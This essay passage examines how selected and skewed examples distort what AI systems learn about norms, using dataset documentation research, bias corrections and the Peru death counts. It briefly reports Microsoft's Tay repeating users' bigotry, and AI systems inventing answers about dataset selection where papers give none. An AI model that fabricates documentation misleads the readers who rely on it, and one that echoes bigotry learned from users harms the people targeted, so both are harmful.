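The learner's own choices could be just as bad. Suppose that in 100 such attacks, shouting and calling the police would save 70 victims and harm no bystanders, while grappling with the attacker would save 75 victims but get 10 bystanders killed. A learner that copied the heroes would save five more victims but lose ten bystanders. An AI system that advised a user to grapple would not be acting bravely, because it would be risking the user's life and not its own.

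Zagzebski has a good reply to part of this. She admires Robert Falcon Scott, who died on an expedition to the South Pole, without wanting to go there herself. She advises imitating an exemplar's character before their acts, and starting with people who are better than oneself, but not so much better that it is unclear how to become like them. She also defines a right act by what exemplars would judge best, and an experienced rescuer might well tell an untrained bystander to stay back. But the learner would need to know the rescuer's judgment, and a video clip of a rescue shows only the act.

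### Do ordinary exemplars motivate people better?

Exemplars may also be worth choosing because they motivate people. *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 59 Korean university students were randomly assigned to read about exemplars who were feasible to emulate, exemplars who were not, or nonmoral subjects such as the news. Students who read about the attainable exemplars later reported more volunteering than the other two groups. Only 54 students completed the study, with 17 to 19 in each group, so this is weak evidence by itself.

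In a second experiment, middle school classes that learned about exemplary peers volunteered more than classes that learned about historical figures. Han's dissertation, *Neuroscientific and social psychological investigation on psychological effects of stories*, describes an eight-week program that appears to be the same experiment. The researchers did not assign students to the classes at random, so other differences between the classes could have contributed to the result.

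The proposed explanation is that people compare themselves with exemplars. A small gap makes them want to catch up, but a very large one can make them feel inferior and resentful, or decide that such conduct is irrelevant to them. The researchers cite an earlier study in which role models inspired students more when the students still had enough time before graduation to match them.

Peers are easier to imitate than Mother Teresa, but they are also more similar to the students. In *Which Moral Exemplars Inspire Prosociality?*, Han, Workman and colleagues separated *attainability*, or how much effort and sacrifice an exemplar's actions require, from *relatability*, or how similar the exemplar's social or cultural background is to the reader's. Relatability mattered more, at least for help that requires little of the helper. A story about a neighbor who did something difficult might therefore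 inspire people more than one about a distant stranger who did something easy.

Extraordinary people may still be worth learning about. *What we can learn from extreme moral exemplars* argues that saints and heroes can inspire wonder without threatening people's view of themselves, and that they complement ordinary mentors.

These findings are a reason to tell students about local volunteers more often than about medalists, but they don't show that the volunteers are typical, because somebody chose them too. It is doubtful that the findings apply to AI systems, since the explanation for them relies on envy and wounded pride.

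### Moral luck and guard rails

The quality of chosen examples depends on the people who choose them. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) makes a broader version of this point about AI systems that learn norms entirely from data. He argues that if such a system has a true moral belief, it has it by luck, because with different data it would have believed the opposite. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day it was repeating their bigotry, and Microsoft took it down.

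Olson proposes giving systems "moral guard rails," a few basic principles that no data can override, such as not harming others. A system would check the norms it learned against these principles. It could treat a bigoted post as evidence of what some people think should be done, but disregard it when working out what should be done.

Olson proposes a test of whether a system depends on luck, adapted from a questionnaire that psychologists have used to study how people distinguish morality from convention. Researchers would first train the system on correctly labeled examples, then on the same examples with the labels reversed, along with false exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop." Afterward, the system's judgments should have changed about conventions, like wearing a suit to a meeting, but not about hitting people with a bat. Olson did not run this test, but it would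 be a good way to check whether a system's moral judgments merely follow its latest examples.

One objection is that somebody has to choose the principles too. Olson admits that his proposal could give the people who write the principles a higher status than the people who supply the data. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society.

Guard rails help only up to a point. A principle against harm doesn't settle whether a bystander who lets a stabbing continue has harmed anyone, so somebody has to decide that as well. A mistaken principle would also be hard to correct, because the system would ignore evidence against it. But people can read and debate a short list of principles more easily than millions of examples, so guard rails make some of the choices visible.

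Guard rails also don't prevent factual errors. A system with firm guard rails against harm could still learn from skewed examples that bystanders rarely help, or that disarming a man with a knife is usually safe.

### Which questions need which examples?

Whether a learner should want representative examples depends on what it is trying to find out.

| Question | Examples that would help answer it |
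|---|---|
| How often do bystanders help? | A representative sample of fights |
| How often does grappling with an armed attacker work, and how often does it get someone killed? | A representative sample of attempts, including failures |
| Do people blame bystanders who don't call the police? | A representative sample of people's reactions |
| At what level of risk do people stop considering help a duty? | Chosen cases that differ only in risk, judged by a representative sample of people |
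| What does skillful help look like? | Chosen examples of people who help well, along with some who help badly |
| What would inspire a student to help? | Chosen examples of people the student can relate to |

Neither a representative record nor a set of chosen cases can settle whether a group's norms are good. Chosen cases can show that two norms conflict, or that a principle has consequences nobody would accept, but the learner then needs reasons to decide which to give up. The learner can use both for the other questions, as long as it knows which one it has.

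## Can dataset documentation reveal how examples were selected?

A learner needs to know how a collection was put together to know what kind of collection it is. *Dataset documentation* is a written description of where a collection came from, who gathered and labeled it, and what it is suitable for. It can reveal a lot about the choices of the people who made the collection, but usually much less about what witnesses, police and reporters had already left out.

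### Datasheets, data statements and archives

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for the makers of a dataset to answer, modeled on the datasheets that describe how an electronic component behaves and what to use it for. The makers should state whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, what that set is, how they drew the sample, and how they checked that it was representative. They should also explain any information missing from individual instances, describe how they labeled, cleaned or removed instances, and state whether they kept the raw data.

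Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They recommend that dataset makers read the questions before collecting any data, while plans are still easy to change. They also oppose automating the answers, because they want the makers to think about what they are doing.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a similar document for collections of speech and writing. The document begins with a "curation rationale" explaining which texts the makers included and why. The paper also distinguishes annotators, who label the texts, from curators, who choose them, even if only by picking the search terms.

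One of their examples is a collection of about 19,000 tweets labeled for studying hate speech. Its creators searched Twitter for contentious terms, some suggested by members of feminist Facebook groups, and added tweets by people who used the terms often. Anyone who reads this description will know not to treat the share of hateful tweets in the collection as an estimate for Twitter as a whole. When a dataset combines older ones, as the Norm Bank does, its makers should attach the data statements for all of them.

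Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, argue that machine learning researchers should learn from archivists, who often decide what to collect before they look at what is available. An archive usually has a mission statement and a more specific collection policy. Archivists judge whether each group of documents fits the policy, and record what they accepted and rejected. These records can show whether a gap in the archive came from an archivist's decision or arose earlier.

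Jo and Gebru apply archivists' methods to WebText, the 8 million documents OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2. OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three more votes for than against. This is a publicity filter, since it required some approval on Reddit. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement for WebText that spells out this rule, and another for a second collection of English from people who seldom write online. They acknowledge that these methods are expensive and give a lot of power to whoever selects the documents.

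### A datasheet for 5,000 rescues

Suppose a team wants to teach an AI system how people act when someone is in danger. The team searches the archives of 12 regional newspapers for articles from 2005 to 2024 that contain both "rescue" and "hero," finds 30,000, and draws 6,000 at random. Three annotators decide whether each rescuer did their duty or went beyond it. The team discards the 1,000 articles on which the annotators disagree, which leaves 5,000.

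The team could answer the main questions on the datasheet like this:

| Topic | The team's answer | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | We drew 6,000 articles at random from 30,000 search results and kept 5,000 | The collection comes from newspaper articles, not from all rescues (publicity filter) |
| Collection method | We searched for "rescue" and "hero" | Rescues that reporters described without the word "hero" are missing (labeling filter) |
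| Missing information | In 3,500 accounts, the reporter did not mention whether anyone else was there | The accounts are poor evidence of how often bystanders help (recording filter, but only for details) |
| Labels | Three annotators from one city judged each act | The labels reflect a few people's idea of duty (labeling filter) |
| Removed instances | We discarded 1,000 accounts on which the annotators disagreed | Many borderline cases are missing (labeling filter) |
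| Raw data | We saved all 6,000 articles | Someone could restore the discarded accounts |

The answers reveal the most about the labeling filter, because the team applied much of it. They only outline the publicity filter: a reader learns that every rescue in the collection made the news, but not which rescues the newspapers ignored. The answers reveal almost nothing about rescues that were never recorded.

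The wording of the standard questions is partly responsible. The question about missing information covers only gaps within individual instances, not rescues that are missing altogether. The sampling questions cover missing instances, but only those in the larger set that the team names. The team can truthfully write that it drew a random sample if it names "articles in our search results" as that set, but if it names "rescues in the region," it has to admit that it doesn't know how likely each rescue was to be included.

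This affects what the system learns. Suppose the victim survived in 4,000 of the 5,000 accounts. That could be because 80% of rescue attempts succeed and successes and failures are equally likely to be included, or because 50% succeed and successes are four times as likely as failures to be included. The team would fill in the datasheet the same way in both cases.

A similar gap appears in a real datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues filled in for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photos of 5,749 people from online news. They identify the source and report that 77.5% of the people are male and only 1.57% are under 20. They answer the question about missing information with "Everything is included in the dataset," which is reasonable given the question's wording. But a reader can't tell how much of the imbalance comes from who appears in the news and how much from later steps,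 such as the software that searched the photos for faces.

It would also help if documentation stated what had to happen before a case could reach the dataset's makers, which kinds of case were least likely to reach them, and whether a *reference sample* exists, meaning a set of similar cases collected without regard to how notable they were. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), a template for documenting data from online platforms, includes a question close to the last of these, about other datasets that measure the same thing.

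For the rescues, the team might point to a coast guard's log of every emergency call. The log would leave out rescues that nobody reported to the coast guard, but it would include failed attempts and many rescues that the newspapers did not cover.

### What filtering removed from a web collection

Outsiders can sometimes document a dataset that its makers described only briefly. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this for C4, a collection of English web pages used to train several large language models. C4's makers started with a copy of much of the web from April 2019 and filtered out, among other pages, those with fewer than five sentences and those containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive phrases.

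Dodge and colleagues compared versions of the collection with and without the word list. The other filters had cut 1.1 billion documents to 395 million, and the word list cut them further to 365 million. It removed about 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining text, so the removed documents were much longer than average. This makes sense because a long document has more chances to contain a banned word.

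The list was a crude way to remove offensive material. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the removed documents were legislative discussions of same-sex marriage, which would have been useful evidence of what people approve and disapprove of.

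The list also removed documents in some dialects more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate each document's most likely dialect. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified many web pages, but the differences are large.

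Even so, the word list explains only a small part of why African American English is so rare in C4. By the same estimates, the dialect makes up 0.07% of the final collection, and restoring everything the list removed would raise this to only about 0.11%. The rest must have other causes, perhaps who publishes web pages, which pages the crawler copied, the other filters, or errors by the software. An audit of only the most visible filter can therefore miss most of the selection.

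The locations of the pages also suggest earlier selection. Computers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of C4's pages. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Many websites use computers outside their writers' countries, so hosting location is a rough measure of where the writers live.

Dodge and colleagues recommend that anyone who filters a web collection document both what they removed and what they kept. The team could study the documents removed from C4 because its makers had published their filtering scripts. Most readers could not have repeated the work, since just running the scripts cost thousands of dollars.

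### How often do people document their data?

Dataset makers write about some topics far more often than others. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduced datasets, most of them popular. A language model searched each paper for information on 30 topics, and people checked its answers for 102 papers. The table shows how often the papers contained any information on six of these topics.

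| Topic | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers labeled only by a model |
|---|---|---|
| How the makers collected the data | 100% | 99% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% | 30% |
| When the makers collected the data | 26% | 21% |
| How they handled missing data | 13% | 5% |

Authors nearly always describe their collection method and acknowledge some limitations, but they rarely discuss missing data. Some datasets have no missing values to handle, so the low figures don't all reflect carelessness. The high figures may overstate how informative the documentation is, because even a brief remark counted. For example, "our data may not be representative" would count as a limitation, but it wouldn't help anyone estimate a recording rate.

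Documentation on the websites where people download datasets is often less complete. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, the largest such site. Only 12.9% had a tag for their intended task, and 10.2% had one for language. Many of these datasets may be small personal projects that nobody else uses, but the documentation for popular datasets also has gaps.

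Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023). They found descriptions of earlier uses for 95% of the datasets, but descriptions of sampling, cleaning or labeling for only 39%, and the collection period for 19%. They classified only 14 of the 100 as samples or reductions of a larger set. This classification depends partly on what counts as a larger set, as it did for the newspaper rescues.

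Better documentation forms could help. Rondina and colleagues found that some kinds of information were present for every dataset on sites with a field for it and absent on sites without one. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required everyone who submitted a dataset in 2026 to include information about responsible use in a standard format. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on a proposed standard from September 2025 that includes a template for datasets.

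Having AI systems fill in the forms would save time, but Arda and colleagues found that the systems tended to supply answers even when a paper contained none. An invented answer about selection is worse than a blank, because readers can at least see from a blank that nobody has explained how the examples were selected.

The companies that build the leading AI models disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of openness and found that training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not fully comparable because the researchers changed both the measures and the set of companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which suggests that companies can disclose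 far more than most of them do.

Companies may have reasons to stay vague about how they selected examples. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet takes time to write and can expose its makers to legal risk or reveal trade secrets.

### What the law requires

Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Where relevant, this documentation must explain where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how people labeled it. Datasheets cover similar topics, but developers prepare this documentation for regulators, so the public may never see it.

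The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main sources, including the web domains that supplied the most content. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data, including its sources, when they collected it, and whether they cleaned or modified it.

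From these public summaries, a reader could learn that a model was trained on a certain newspaper's website, but not which rescues the newspaper ignored. Neither law requires developers to find that out.

It is unclear how much European rules have increased openness about training data so far. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on transparency than others. But most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, not about what went into building them.

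### Does describing the data help?

A system trained on the team's 5,000 rescues learns from the same skewed collection of accounts whether or not anyone writes a datasheet. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of objection in its title and proposes automated measures of data quality. Gebru and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that datasheets are neither proof of what a dataset contains nor a complete solution to bias. A datasheet could do harm if the words "random sample" reassured readers who never checked what the sample came from.

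People need to know how a collection was selected before they can correct it. C4's makers published their word list and scripts, so Dodge and colleagues could recover the 30 million documents that the list had removed, and developers could put them back without using any statistics. The rescue team could do the same with the 1,000 accounts on which its annotators disagreed, and could repeat its search without the word "hero."

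Documentation can also prevent mistakes even if nobody corrects the data. A researcher who reads that every account came from a newspaper may decide not to use the collection to estimate how often rescues succeed. A specific description of how examples were selected, like those in the plaxium experiments, will probably help readers more than a general warning about bias.

Rescues that newspapers did not report are harder to correct for, because the team has no discarded files to restore. It would need to estimate how much more likely newspapers were to report some kinds of rescue than others, which would require evidence from outside its own collection.

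## Can the skew be corrected?

A learner that knows how likely each kind of case was to be recorded can correct the skew by dividing the number of recorded cases of each kind by that kind's recording rate. In the example of the well-meaning news outlet, the record contains 9 fights with help, recorded at a rate of 1%, and 50 without help, recorded at 50%. Each recorded fight with help therefore stands for 100 fights and each one without help stands for two, which gives the true totals of 900 and 100. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*, because the weight of each case is one divided by its recording rate.

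The correction is accurate only if the recording rates are. A learner that believed fights with help were recorded at a rate of 5% instead of 1% would estimate 180 of them instead of 900, and would conclude that bystanders help 64% of the time. Low rates make the estimate imprecise even when the learner knows them exactly. Chance could easily have put 6 or 12 fights with help in the record instead of 9, and the estimate would then have been 600 or 1,200. If fights with help never enter the record, it is compatible with any number of them.

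A learner that doesn't know the rates can still try a range of them. If fights without help are between 10 and 100 times as likely to enter this record as fights with help, the odds formula puts the true rate of help between 64% and 95%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that bystanders usually help. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) applies this kind of check, called a sensitivity analysis, to more complicated statistical models.

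### Can researchers repair newspaper data?

Protest researchers have argued for decades about whether they can estimate how often newspapers cover different kinds of protest accurately enough to correct for selection bias. They can compare a newspaper's coverage with police records for a few years, work out which protests the paper tends to cover, and use the result to adjust for bias in its coverage of other years.

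Earl and colleagues describe two corrections of this kind, proposed by Simon Hug and Dominique Wisler. One weights each protest by characteristics such as its size. The other first models which protests get coverage, then accounts for this when answering the researcher's question. Both assume that the way newspapers choose which protests to cover stays the same over time, and the second also requires a full list of protests to compare with the coverage.

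Earl and colleagues think that newspaper data are good enough for careful use. They cite a study in which newspapers covered 78% of rallies, similar to the response rate of a good national survey. They also cite research that found coverage habits to be fairly stable in national newspapers, though less so in local ones. When Hug and Wisler corrected a model of violence at protests, the effect they were studying became larger, so the uncorrected data had understated it, at least in that case.

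Ortiz, Myers and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (2005). They simulated 100 cities, giving each a random number of riots unrelated to the share of its residents who were Black. They then removed more riots from the record in whiter cities, because real newspapers had missed more riots there. Over 100 repetitions, this raised the average correlation between riots and the share of Black residents from about zero to 0.32, so anyone analyzing the remaining riots would have found a relationship that did not exist.

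They also argue that corrections fail because newspapers' habits change. They modeled which riots the *New York Times* covered in 1968 and 1969. Only two factors were statistically significant in both years: whether the riot was in New York State and whether it took place at a college. A correction based on 1968 would have adjusted the 1969 data for the wrong factors.

This comparison probably overstates the change, because a factor can be significant one year and not the next by chance. For example, the estimated effect of a city's share of Black residents was 1.84 in 1968 and 1.22 in 1969, with standard errors of 0.60 and 0.65, so the estimates are compatible with no change. The same is true of every other factor in the two models.

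Ortiz and colleagues' monthly figures are better evidence. The share of riots that a single newspaper covered varied from month to month, from under 20% to over 60%. A researcher who measured the rate in a 60% month and applied it to a 20% month would estimate 33 riots for every 100 that occurred. Some of this variation may come from changes in the kinds of riots that occurred, which a good model could account for, but assuming that all of it does is risky.

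The corrections are therefore believable for newspapers and periods that researchers have checked against a fuller list, and much less so for others. Alternatives to newspapers are scarce. Lorenzini et al. accept that any method captures only some protests, and note that most research on the subject still relies on newspapers. The problem is worse for everyday kindness than for protests, because there are no police records of it to check against.

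### When recording depends on something nobody saw

Correcting for recording rates can fail even when the rates are exact, because a learner often has only the rates for visible features, such as the type of street. If cameras capture 4% of fights on quiet streets, the learner will count each recorded fight there 25 times. But if operators save only the fights that look most dangerous, the weighted sample will still leave out the milder ones.

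*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) tested in a simulation whether this kind of skew can be corrected. Machine-learning models predicted an outcome from data in which a hidden factor affected both the outcome and whether the case was recorded. Each model gave a range that was supposed to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Where recorded cases were scarce and the hidden factor was strong, the ranges from ordinary models contained it only 64.4% of the time. Reweighting by the exact recording rates for the visible features lowered this to 43.1%, because it gave the most weight to the most unusual cases.

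Howe then tried a correction that the economist James Heckman introduced in 1979. It estimates two things together: what determines whether a case is recorded, and what determines the outcome. For cases with the same visible features,

average recorded outcome = true average + ρσλ

where ρ is the correlation between the hidden influences on recording and on the outcome, σ is how much the outcome varies for hidden reasons, and λ is a number that grows as recording becomes less likely. If the learner can estimate the last term, it can subtract it.

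To correct the skew reliably, the learner needs an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a case is recorded but has no effect on the outcome. A distant plane crash could be an instrument for news about street fights, because it pushes some fights out of the paper but doesn't change what bystanders did. If the stories printed on busy news days differ from those printed on slow days, the difference shows how editors choose.

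With an instrument, the corrected ranges contained the outcome 88.9% of the time, close to the intended 90%. Without one, the same correction's ranges contained it only 40.3% of the time. Another version reached 84.7% without an instrument, but only because its ranges were wide. Its predictions were still badly off, and a learner that checked only how often the ranges contained the outcome could easily conclude that the correction had worked.

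Howe got similar but weaker results with real data on house prices and wine quality, after removing cases according to a known rule. The correction also failed on the benchmark scores that AI researchers choose to report in their papers, a real record with no obvious instrument. In 8 of 13 attempts it estimated a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a standard sign that the method has failed. None of these tests involved norms, but moral examples seldom have an obvious instrument either.

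### Estimating what is on no list

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how much both of them miss. Suppose a newspaper reported 60 rescues in a region and a charity recorded 50, and 15 rescues are on both lists. The newspaper caught 15 of the charity's 50 rescues, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all rescues, then its 60 rescues are 30% of the total, which must be

60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different rescues, so 105 are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations.

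The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a rescue any more or less likely to be on the other. Famous rescues tend to be on both. If they raised the overlap from 15 to 30, the estimate would fall to 100, even if there had really been 200 rescues. The overlap can also be too small, as when a charity records only rescues that the newspapers ignored, and then the estimate is too high. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If the learner recognized only 10 of the 15 shared rescues, it would estimate 300.

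We can't tell from the lists alone whether the assumption is right. The first column of this table gives the odds that a rescue on the newspaper's list is also on the charity's list, divided by the odds that a rescue not on the newspaper's list is on the charity's.

| Assumed ratio of odds | Rescues on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 148 |
| 1 (no connection) | 105 | 200 |
| 2 | 210 | 305 |
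| 4 | 420 | 515 |

Every row fits the 95 known rescues perfectly. With a third list, a learner can use the rescues on any one list to check whether the other two are related, but it still has to assume something about the rescues that appear on no list. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that such an assumption is needed with any number of lists, and that models that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They advise researchers who can't justify an assumption to give no estimate.

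### Counting the dead in Peru

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that studies state violence, has used overlapping lists in several countries. Its best-known dispute is about Peru, where government forces fought the Maoist guerrillas of the Shining Path from 1980 to 2000. The group's researchers worked with Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission to combine six lists of people killed, which named 21,951 different victims. In *How many Peruvians have died* (2003), Ball, Asher and colleagues estimated the total at 69,280, which differed considerably from earlier figures.

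The lists differed sharply on who was responsible for the deaths. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, report that one human rights organization attributed 92.5% of the deaths on its list to the state and 2.5% to the Shining Path. On the commission's own list, the Shining Path accounted for 51.3%. Someone with only the first list would have concluded that the Shining Path was responsible for a very small share of the deaths.

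This disagreement also made the Shining Path's victims hard to count. The commission's list had 9,034 of them, but the other five lists had only 707 records between them, so there was very little overlap. The researchers estimated the total for both sides together, then subtracted a separate estimate of the state's victims. This gave 31,331 deaths caused by the Shining Path.

Rendon objected that the subtraction was unreliable. In 26 of 58 regions, the chosen model predicted a negative number of killings for at least one combination of lists, which is impossible. He instead estimated the number directly in the nine regions with enough overlap and extrapolated to the rest, which gave 18,341. Ball replied in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* that the nine regions were not typical, and that Rendon's method gave fewer deaths than interviewers had since documented.

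That last point rests on a government survey, released after the commission's report, that brought the number of documented Shining Path victims to 17,687. Rendon answers that this is much closer to his estimate than to 31,331. But the count leaves out undocumented victims, so the true total is probably higher.

The overlap between the survey and the older lists is more informative. The survey listed 12,442 victims of the Shining Path, and 4,090 of them were among the 9,336 on the older lists. The simple formula gives 9,336 × 12,442 / 4,090, or about 28,400. If Rendon's total were right, the older lists would have contained about half of all victims, but they contained only a third of those in the survey. His total could still be right if families who had already testified were less likely to take part in the survey. Otherwise, the overlap suggests a total much closer to the commission's.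 Even then, Rendon may be right that the commission's method was unsound, since an unsound method can give a roughly correct answer.

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues later reanalyzed the conflict with all seven lists and a newer model. Their preferred estimate is 58,234 deaths, with a 95% range of 56,741 to 61,289. When they assumed less about how likely a killing was to be listed, they got 65,958, which is well outside that range, so the range doesn't cover uncertainty about that assumption. The estimate of deaths attributed to the Shining Path stayed close to 34,000 either way, while the estimate for the state rose from 22,331 to 29,391.

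The method would be harder to apply to good deeds because the researchers in Peru matched victims mainly by name, and someone who calms down a fight and walks away usually leaves no name. Acts that people keep secret from everyone are on no list and don't affect the overlap, so the method can't count them.

### Collecting a reference sample

The most reliable remedy is to collect a reference sample. Suppose researchers choose hours and streets at random, watch everything the cameras record there, and find that bystanders helped in 90 of 100 fights. They can then estimate that bystanders help in about 90% of fights on those streets, give or take 6 percentage points, and this estimate doesn't depend on which fights newspapers report.

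The sample also helps correct the larger record. The true odds of help were 9 to 1 and the recorded odds were 9 to 50, so fights without help were 50 times as likely to enter the record as fights with help. The researchers can apply that ratio to older records from the same streets, if the ratio was the same then. They would need new samples from time to time to check whether it changes, which is also the best answer to the worry about newspapers' changing habits.

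Finding fights by watching street camera footage is slow. If a street has one fight for every 100 hours of footage, finding 100 fights takes about 10,000 hours. The cameras also record many people who weren't in a fight and never agreed to take part. Researchers could reduce the harm by noting only how each fight ended and deleting the footage, but then nobody could check their judgments later. Street cameras also can't show how people treat one another at home.

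Surveys and diaries can cover private life. Researchers could ask randomly chosen people to write down every evening whether they saw someone in trouble and what they did. This would record small favors that no reporter would mention. But people forget, and many would rather not admit that they walked past someone who needed help. Keeping a diary might also make them more helpful than usual.

Choosing people at random doesn't ensure that they answer. In *Who Is Missing From the Data?*, Ball describes working for South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in the 1990s. The leaders of the Inkatha Freedom Party, one side in a conflict that killed more than 18,000 people, discouraged their supporters from giving statements. Near the end, senior commissioners warned that people who gave no statement could not receive compensation. Party members then came forward in large numbers, bringing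 their total to over 8,000 statements, more than a third of all those collected. Without the warning, the commission would have heard much less from that side, and Ball still wonders about smaller parties that never encouraged their members to take part.

For some acts, a good reference sample would be dangerous. For example, authorities looking for fugitives would want a complete list of the people hiding them.

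### Changing the examples

Developers could also supplement a learner's data with ordinary acts of help, failed rescues, and cases in which someone was right not to act, such as a man who can't swim and calls for help instead of jumping into a river. These examples would show the learner what help usually looks like, how it can go wrong, and where the duty to help ends.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested a similar remedy on AI systems that work with images and text. These systems learn from captions, which have the same reporting bias as other text. In one collection of about two billion captions, only about 0.1% actually described where one thing was in relation to another. Captions also rarely mention what is absent from a picture, much as people rarely write about someone who sensibly stayed out of a fight.

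Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem. Changing the instructions given to caption writers worked better. People describing the same photos mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often with instructions from two newer projects as with instructions from an older one. When Kamath and colleagues wrote their own instructions, people also described what was absent and what happened before or after. Models trained on such captions got better at these tasks.

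Something similar might work for norms. Instead of asking people for stories about helping, researchers could ask about the last time they saw someone in trouble, what everyone there did, and why any bystanders did nothing. Nobody in the study tried this, and counting objects in a photo is much simpler than judging conduct, but the gaps in both cases come from reporting bias.

Adding examples corrects the proportions only if developers add the right number. A record of 9 fights with help and 50 without would need 441 more fights with help to match the true rate of 90%, and developers could get that number only from a reference sample. Copying the 9 recorded fights until there were 450 would fix the proportion, but the learner would still have only nine distinct examples of people helping. If those fights made the news because the helper was famous, the learner might infer that most helpers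 are famous.

The other option is to leave the examples unchanged and tell the learner how they were selected. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) does this for statistical models by building the selection process into the model. For the street fights, a program could simulate many cities with different rates of help, pass each city's fights through the same filter as the real ones, and learn which rates produce a record like the real one. It would find that a record of 9 and 50 is typical of a city where bystanders help 90% of the time.

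The correction works only if the filter is described correctly, and the usual checks won't reveal a mistake. A model that ignores the filter and estimates that bystanders help 15% of the time will predict the next batch of recorded fights very well, because they pass through the same filter. Its success will look like evidence that the estimate holds for fights in general.

Developers could give language models such information in plain words, for example by adding a note to each news story saying that the newspaper rarely covers fights that end peacefully. People in the experiments on imaginary animals and rocks made good use of explanations like this. The notes might not change what a language model learns from thousands of news stories, but developers could test this by training two models on the same stories, one with the notes and one without.

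### Why no weight can make an act right

All these remedies change a learner's estimate of how common each kind of case is, but not the recorded verdicts about what was right in each case. If everyone who described a beating called it deserved, any weighted average of their verdicts will also be "deserved."

More accurate numbers can still change a moral judgment that depends on facts, such as whether to jump into a river to save someone or call a rescue team. But the learner must also judge that saving more people is better, and it can't get that judgment from the weights.

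The estimates for Peru have the same limit. Overlapping lists can help answer the factual question of whether the Shining Path or the state killed more people, but finding that one side killed fewer doesn't make any of its killings more acceptable.
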